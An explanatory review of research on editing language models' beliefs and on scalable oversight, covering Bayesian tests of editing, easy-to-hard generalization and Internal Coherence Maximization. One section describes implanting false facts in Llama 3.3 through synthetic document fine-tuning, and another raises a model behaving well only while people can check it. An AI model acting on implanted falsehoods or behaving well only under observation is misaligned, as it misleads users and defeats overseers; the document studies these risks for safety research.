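Even a model with a single set of beliefs may have no way to revise them. The text it trained on never changed, so it had little need to learn how to respond to new information. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* tracks how much probability a model gives to the right answer during a game of Twenty Questions. Recent Qwen3 models struggled to update on the replies, even when the researchers controlled for the quality of the questions. After fine-tuning, smaller "student" models could make coherent updates, so it seems models can learn this ability.

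### A test against an ideal reasoner

To avoid some of these problems, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right response to every edit. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote them as bare sentences such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". The sentences use ten relations in five pairs, and in each pair one property makes the other more or less likely. For example, place of education affects occupation, and place of birth affects citizenship. To add noise, they wrote ten sentences for each fact, at least six of them with the correct ending. Other sentences labelled claims as true or false, or joined them with "and", "or" and "not".

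The corpus came to 204 million tokens. Hase and colleagues used it to train a transformer with 83 million parameters from scratch, and the model memorised more than 90 percent of the facts. They then fitted a Bayesian model to the same corpus as an ideal reasoner. It counts how often each object $o_i$ appears with a given subject and relation, adds 1 to each count as a prior, and divides by the total:

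$$p(o_i) = \frac{1 + n_i}{\sum_j (1 + n_j)}$$

In an invented example, a person could have attended three schools. School A appears 8 times in the corpus, School B once and School C never. The probabilities are 9/12, 2/12 and 1/12. An edit counts as a number of extra observations, called its weight. An edit to School C with a weight of 1,000 raises that school's probability to 1,001/1,012, or about 0.99. A weight of 208 is enough for 0.95, since (1 + 208)/(12 + 208) = 209/220. In the published results, each edit has the smallest weight that makes the new answer at least 95 percent likely.

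A new school should also change the person's likely occupation. For each possible school, the Bayesian model multiplies the probability that the person went there by the share of its students who have a given occupation, then adds up the results. The last two columns of this table contain invented shares for the same example.

| School | Probability before the edit | Probability after the edit | Architects | Politicians |
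|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9/12 | 9/220 | 70% | 10% |
| B | 2/12 | 2/220 | 20% | 30% |
| C | 1/12 | 209/220 | 10% | 80% |

Before the edit, the person has a 57 percent probability of being an architect and a 19 percent probability of being a politician. After the edit, these probabilities are 13 and 77 percent, although the edit did not mention an occupation.

Hase and colleagues edited the language model with a form of fine-tuning very similar to ROME. The edits always worked on the edited sentence and hardly affected other subjects. But when an edit should also have changed a second answer about the same subject, accuracy on that answer fell from 97 percent to 1 percent. It fell because the right answer had changed and the model almost never gave the new one, so the drop does not show that the edits erased what the model knew.

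In one case, Hase and his colleagues edited the model to change where Grace Stone Coates studied to San Salvador University. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make this inference. It did not even rate the sentence about her new university as true. Its probabilities for sentences with "and", "or" and "not" were about as inconsistent with logic before the edits as after, so editing did not cause that problem.

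The experiment tested only one small model and one editing method, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better. They gave the Bayesian model the dependencies between properties, but the language model had to infer them from the text. A Bayesian model with different assumptions would have given different target answers.

One of these assumptions, that occupation in the artificial world depends only on the school, makes the test particularly strict. It means the Bayesian model treats sentences about Coates's own occupation only as more data about her school's students. A human reader who had seen several sentences calling her a producer would have good reason to keep believing them after learning that she had studied elsewhere. The 1 percent figure therefore shows how far the model was from this ideal reasoner, but probably overstates how unreasonable its answers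 were. By Hofweber and colleagues' standard, a model that has only learned to predict text also has no beliefs. The experiment is best read as a test of what an edit changes, and it doesn't show how a truth-seeking model would revise its beliefs.

### Should researchers give up on editing?

Yuval Pinter and Michael Elhadad drew a more radical conclusion in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon* (2023). As Hase and colleagues summarise it, Pinter and Elhadad argue that nobody should treat language models as editable stores of knowledge, because the models are too unreliable and too hard to edit. They recommend work on alternatives, such as having models look up facts in documents that people can easily update. They recognise that these documents may conflict with what a model has already learned.

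Hase and colleagues reply that editing is necessary because models have to learn new facts over time and people should be able to control a model's individual beliefs. This shows why a working method would be valuable, but it doesn't answer the criticism that current methods don't work, and their own results tend to support that criticism. For a fact that changes often, such as the name of a prime minister, looking it up in a document seems better. But documents don't help when developers need to remove dangerous knowledge from the weights. Hase also hopes to correct undesired behaviour by changing the beliefs behind it, and an updated document might not do that.

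### Implanting facts in larger models

A more recent study suggests that the method of editing makes a large difference. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant false facts in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They measured how deeply the model believed each fact by testing whether it affected related answers, whether it survived challenges, and whether the model represented it internally like a true one. The 24 facts ranged from plausible recent events to obvious falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

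Slocum and colleagues compared three methods. The first was to state the fact in a persuasive prompt. The second was AlphaEdit, which edits selected weights much as ROME does. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model wrote 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. The target model was then fine-tuned on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web texts. Adding the web texts kept the model from bringing up the fact in unrelated conversations.

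AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. Like the edits in the artificial world, it often implanted one aspect of a fact without a coherent set of related beliefs. Prompting changed related answers, but models often abandoned the belief when challenged. Fine-tuning on documents worked much better. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. Models trained on the false law of gravity changed their estimates of how likely astronomers are to find exoplanets.

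Each set of documents started from a description of a whole world in which the fact was true, including background and likely consequences. For gravity, the description could say whether the length of a year also changes. This handles the problem of many possible worlds by choosing one. But the model then read about some of the consequences and did not have to infer them, so the results don't show that it revised its beliefs as a Bayesian would. Slocum and colleagues did not compare the model's credences with those of an ideal reasoner.

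Most of the implanted beliefs were hard to change. When Slocum and colleagues told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, its belief fell only slightly. In debates with a second model that pointed out contradictions, it often defended the false claim with details from the documents. They also tested Qwen3-32B on six facts with up to about 1,200 tokens of thinking, and more reasoning before the answer made little difference.

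Obvious falsehoods were more fragile. A model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of a smaller model to separate true statements from implanted falsehoods. The classifiers detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones: all of those about events after the model's training data ended, and three of five about earlier events.

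These results again raise the conflict between accepting edits and resisting falsehoods. The method that makes a developer's correction last would also let anyone else able to fine-tune the model implant a lasting falsehood, and arguing with the model afterwards would probably not remove it.

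## Training models on tasks that people cannot label

Model editing needs a known right answer, and nobody has one for many of the tasks that people might want to give an AI system. Filan and Hase discussed the example of a model that runs a company. It would take complex actions over a long period, and its supervisors could not check them all. Dario Amodei and colleagues named this problem scalable oversight in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). The problem limits reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots, which rewards answers that people rate highly. Hase was one of many co-authors of a 2023 survey of that method's weaknesses, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

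Hase came to the subject through interpretability. During his internship at the Allen Institute for AI, he and his colleagues were studying a method by Collin Burns and others for extracting knowledge from a model without labels. When they reread the paper, they realised that it was really about oversight. Since people can label plenty of easier questions, they then considered training models on those.

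### Training on easy questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, took questions with known answers, sorted them by difficulty, and pretended that nobody could label the hard ones. They wanted to measure easy-to-hard generalization, which is how well a model does on hard problems after being trained or prompted only with easy ones. Their measure, Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR), compares a model's accuracy on hard questions after it has seen easy examples, hard examples or none:

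$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

Suppose a model answers 50 percent of the hard questions correctly without examples, 58 percent with easy examples and 60 percent with hard ones. Its SGR is (58 − 50) / (60 − 50), or 80 percent.

The team used seven measures of hardness: school grade, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required (from remembering to evaluating), the number of reasoning steps, the length of the question, the length of the answer, and how poorly smaller models predict the answer. Accuracy generally fell as hardness rose on each measure, but the measures correlated only weakly with one another. A question may be hard because it needs rare knowledge, even if it needs no reasoning, or because it needs a long argument from common knowledge, so a good result on one measure might not hold for another. Hase had hoped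 to find out which kind of hardness matters most, but no dataset had all seven measures, and he did not think the data could answer the question.

The table gives the main results for Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Each prompt contained eight or ten solved examples. The margins are 95 percent confidence intervals, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Questions | Easy | Hard | SGR |
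|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| MMLU (five subjects) | Mathematics, science and computing | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no trivia that combines several facts | 1–2 steps | 4–5 steps | 72% ± 93 |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

Two other ways of sorting the ARC questions gave 98 and 100 percent, so all the main estimates fall between 70 and 100 percent. The estimates are much less certain outside ARC. Hase and colleagues call the results statistically significant, but the p-value for MMLU and StrategyQA is 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. SGR can also make a small benefit look large. Across all MMLU questions, examples of mixed difficulty raised accuracy from 48 to 57 percent, so even a perfect SGR there would be a gain of only about nine points.

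The benefit shrank when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. High-school examples worked about as well as college ones for college-level science and mathematics. The SGR was 74 percent with 8th-grade examples and fell to 57 percent with 3rd-grade examples, which is still surprisingly high for such easy questions.

Easy data can be the better choice, because hard data costs more and contains more errors. When Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, spending the same budget on easy data gave better results on hard questions more often than not. They also tested what happens when annotators mislabel hard questions twice as often as easy ones. On MMLU, easy data gave better results once the error rates reached 10 percent for easy data and 20 percent for hard data. Such error rates are plausible, since people with or studying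 for a PhD get up to 40 percent of some specialised physics problems wrong.

### Why easy examples help

Third-grade questions help a model pass a college exam, which is odd because a person who has only finished third grade can't pass one. Hase's explanation is that the questions elicit knowledge and skills the model already has. A model trained on many biology textbooks may have learned the principles of the subject, and a few easy questions get it to apply them and answer correctly.

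But the examples might only show the model the format, such as choosing one of four options. To test this, Hase and colleagues wrote prompts with trivial questions in the same format, such as which of cheese, an apple, a carrot or bread is usually yellow. In three of four comparisons, the best prompt with real examples did significantly better than the other prompts. Hase told Filan that the trivial questions accounted for perhaps half of the effect, though he called the estimate noisy. He thinks a model needs to be prompted both to be truthful and to do biology.

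### OpenAI's weak-to-strong study

Around the same time, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), in which a weaker model labels data and a stronger one trains on those labels. The weaker model stands in for people who supervise an AI system more capable than themselves.

In OpenAI's paper, the weak model labels every question as well as it can, so the strong model learns from questions of all difficulties, with some wrong answers mixed in. In the easy-to-hard study, the labels are correct but cover only easy questions. Hase sees the two setups as ends of a spectrum. A supervisor who knows the limits of their own knowledge can move from the first to the second by leaving out the questions they are unsure of. OpenAI's paper also included an easy-to-hard experiment, and as Hase recalls, it gave better results than the noisy labels. He added that OpenAI's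 fine-tuning seemed to depend on stopping at the right moment, whereas his team could keep fitting the easy data and performance on hard questions kept rising.

The studies also measure progress from different baselines. OpenAI starts from the weak supervisor's accuracy, and Hase and colleagues start from the strong model's accuracy without any training. The choice can change the result greatly. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 40 percent and the strong model scores 60 percent untrained, 62 percent after training on the weak labels and 70 percent after training on correct ones. By OpenAI's measure, weak supervision recovers 22 of 30 points, or 73 percent. From the untrained baseline, it recovers 2 of 10, or 20 percent. Hase notes that untrained models do sometimes beat laypeople, and in those cases the untrained baseline gives a better idea of what the supervision itself adds.

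### Is oversight easier than people thought?

Hase and colleagues conclude that scalable oversight "may be easier than previously thought". But their hard questions all had known answers, which were needed to grade the models. They acknowledge that the results may not extend to questions that no amount of human effort can answer reliably, such as unsolved scientific problems. They also could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions in training, in which case easy examples might have helped the models recall answers rather than work them out.

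Filan asked Hase whether the experiments are unrepresentative of novel tasks, because the model already knew how to do the ones tested, or great news, because models know more than they show. Hase replied that each reading fits a different use. If a very capable model probably knows how to do a task and people only need to steer it, the results are promising. If the task is truly new, older research on compositional generalization is a better guide, because it tests whether a model can combine familiar skills in unfamiliar ways. Neural networks often failed those tests, though Hase suspects that pretraining now gives them more of the skills they need to combine.

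Values may be harder still. A model needs knowledge of the world for almost anything it does, but Filan worried that it could behave well during training only because this served some other goal. Hase agreed that learning biology and learning to respect human values "just feel like different things", and that results for values could be worse. He wants researchers to run the same kind of experiment on values, by giving a model incomplete feedback about which actions are harmful and then carefully checking its behaviour in situations the feedback did not cover. This would measure how far good behaviour extends, but it would not detect a model that behaves well only while people can check. The optimistic conclusion therefore holds best for tasks where the model already has the knowledge and has no reason to withhold it.

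Llama 2 dates from 2023, and tests on newer models give a mixed picture. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty with item response theory, a tool from educational testing. It estimates the difficulty $\beta$ of each question and the ability $\theta$ of each test-taker together, so that the probability of a correct answer is

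$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

Kordi and colleagues used the published benchmark results of thousands of language models to divide each of six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty. They then fine-tuned models of up to 14 billion parameters on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels, and sometimes left a model worse than before at more distant ones.

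This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because difficulty for models was largely unrelated to difficulty for people. Oversight concerns questions that people find hard to label, and a model may find many of those easy. The models had also already been instruction-tuned, so easy examples may have had less left to elicit. Still, Hase and colleagues also found high SGR with their own model-based measure of hardness, so some disagreement remains.

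The training method may explain part of it. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), Qwen models trained on 802 small problems, each with an underlying graph of at most 14 nodes and edges in total. Every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on larger problems, and a form of reinforcement learning helped most.

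### Internal Coherence Maximization

If easy labels mainly bring out what a model already knows, developers may not need human labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* with an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). Jiaxin Wen led the work, mostly with researchers at Anthropic, and Hase is one of its fifteen authors. ICM searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another and that do not contradict each other. Developers then train the model on these labels.

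For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

$$U(D) = \alpha\,\sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how much probability the model assigns to each label given all the others. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. For example, the following labels get a high score because they all follow from the same idea of harmlessness: "lying is more harmless than honesty" (false), "honesty is more harmless than lying" (true), "cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code" (false), and "writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on a software test" (true).

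Without $I(D)$, the search could simply call everything true, since a label is easy to predict when all the others are the same. On one dataset this almost always happened. Even with the penalty, it can pay to accept contradictions. Suppose the model gives each of the four sensible labels a probability of 0.9, but would give "true" a probability of 0.99 if every label were "true". With $\alpha$ at 50, the usual starting value, the sensible labels score about −21. The uniform ones score about −2, less 4 points for their two contradictions if the formula counts each pair in both directions, so they still win. The search therefore also repairs contradictions directly:

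1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the rest.
3. If this contradicts an existing label, try the consistent combinations for the pair and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, keep the change only with a probability that shrinks as the loss grows and the search goes on.
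5. Return to step 2, sometimes picking an example that already has a label, so that the search can correct early mistakes.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models with labels from different sources. Gold labels are a dataset's own correct answers.

| Task | Gold labels | Human annotators' labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge solutions to GSM8K problems | 78.1% | – | 77.0% |
| Judge answers to questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | – | 90.9% |
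| Choose the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | – | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Tell which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | – | 79.7% |

The blog task represents tasks where models surpass people. Five human annotators reached about 60 percent accuracy, while the model with ICM labels reached roughly 80 percent. Wen and colleagues write that they were very sceptical of their results at first. They removed the gold labels from the data files and reran the algorithm, and one co-author replicated the findings with separate code.

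They also built a task that ICM could not solve. They imagined a developer who likes poems about the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better without mentioning this preference. ICM did no better than chance, because it can only find concepts the model already connects with the task. People would still have to say what they want and check that the model has understood.

Common moral views should be easier to elicit than a private taste in poems, since people write about them so much. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei use ICM on three benchmark datasets to study whether pretrained models can already reason about morality. High accuracy would not fully answer Filan's worry, because a model can recognise a wrong action without being disposed to avoid it.

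In their most ambitious test, Wen and colleagues used ICM to train a general assistant. They labeled 5,000 pairs of responses with ICM, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to score an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet during reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with high-quality human labels. The two scored about equally well on average, though the ICM version did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they don't directly show which assistant people would prefer.

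The result had looked better with a smaller model. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post on the first version of the work, Wen, Ankner and colleagues reported that an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku outperformed its human-supervised counterpart. The reward models in the later version show a similar pattern. With 5,000 examples, ICM slightly beat human labels for Haiku but fell behind them for Sonnet, which made better use of the human labels on two difficult test sets. This is a problem for a method meant for the strongest models, although Wen and colleagues expect ICM's advantage to return once models are far better than people at the task.

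### What makes it work

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues examined which parts of ICM matter. One of them, Fabien Roger, also worked on the original study. Adding examples with random labels to the prompt recovered 53 to 93 percent of the performance gap between using no examples and using many gold-labelled ones. A simple procedure that feeds the model's predictions back as new examples, after removing contradictions, recovered 83 to 100 percent. This suggests that matching the performance of gold labels on these datasets is not very hard.

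They also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code and the original settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before ICM had finished 256 examples. A user without gold labels would not know when to stop. Other researchers told them about similar problems.

The TruthfulQA result has another weakness. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule for finding contradictions used the correct answers, because it required two responses to the same question to get the same label if both were true or both were false. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and its wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. If the model recognises one of these as wrong, the rule makes it reject the others too. ICM therefore received some indirect information about the correct labels.

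When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data from about 2,000 to 30,000 examples, accuracy with gold labels rose by about 10 points. Their simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some collapsed. A likely reason is that a large labelled dataset teaches a model new things, while unsupervised methods can only elicit what it already knows. The researchers did not test ICM at this size.

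*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as their joint log-probability under the pretrained model, which predicts each answer from the ones before it. ICM instead predicts each label from all the others, so it is closely related to the paper's method but not an exact case of it. Feeding predictions back to the model approximates the paper's method.

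In their example, someone has a 30 percent chance of using mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers, at 35 percent, and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries. But the chance of mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries together is only 17.5 percent, so mayonnaise on both is the most coherent answer. Judging answers together can therefore give a different result from judging each one alone.

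The model can also describe a coherent set of answers briefly, and statisticians have long favoured short descriptions to guard against overfitting. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among methods of this kind, the one whose starting assumptions best match the source of the data has the highest guaranteed accuracy in the worst case. For language, a pretrained model is the best available approximation of that source, so the supervision comes from text that people wrote. Qiu and colleagues stress that a better guarantee need not mean better results on typical problems, and they have not compared their approach with other forms of regularization.

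Coherent answers can still be false. Qiu and colleagues reply that pretraining makes most coherent falsehoods unlikely, because they conflict with too much else in the training text. This argument is weaker for mistakes that are common in that text.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods on data in which a feature other than truth stands out. They did not test ICM, but they did test the less compute-intensive method of feeding predictions back, as well as classifiers that read a model's internal activations. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method sorted the statements more by political leaning than by truth. Adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem lowered most methods' accuracy by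 more than 10 points.

Training on easy data did not reliably avoid these failures. In one test, Canavan and colleagues trained a classifier on simple comparisons of numbers and used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. That was the best result when nearly all the unlabelled training examples were safe, as they would be in practice. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the figure fell to 67 percent. In real use, nobody would have the correct labels needed to detect such a drop, so a method could keep failing until it caused serious harm.
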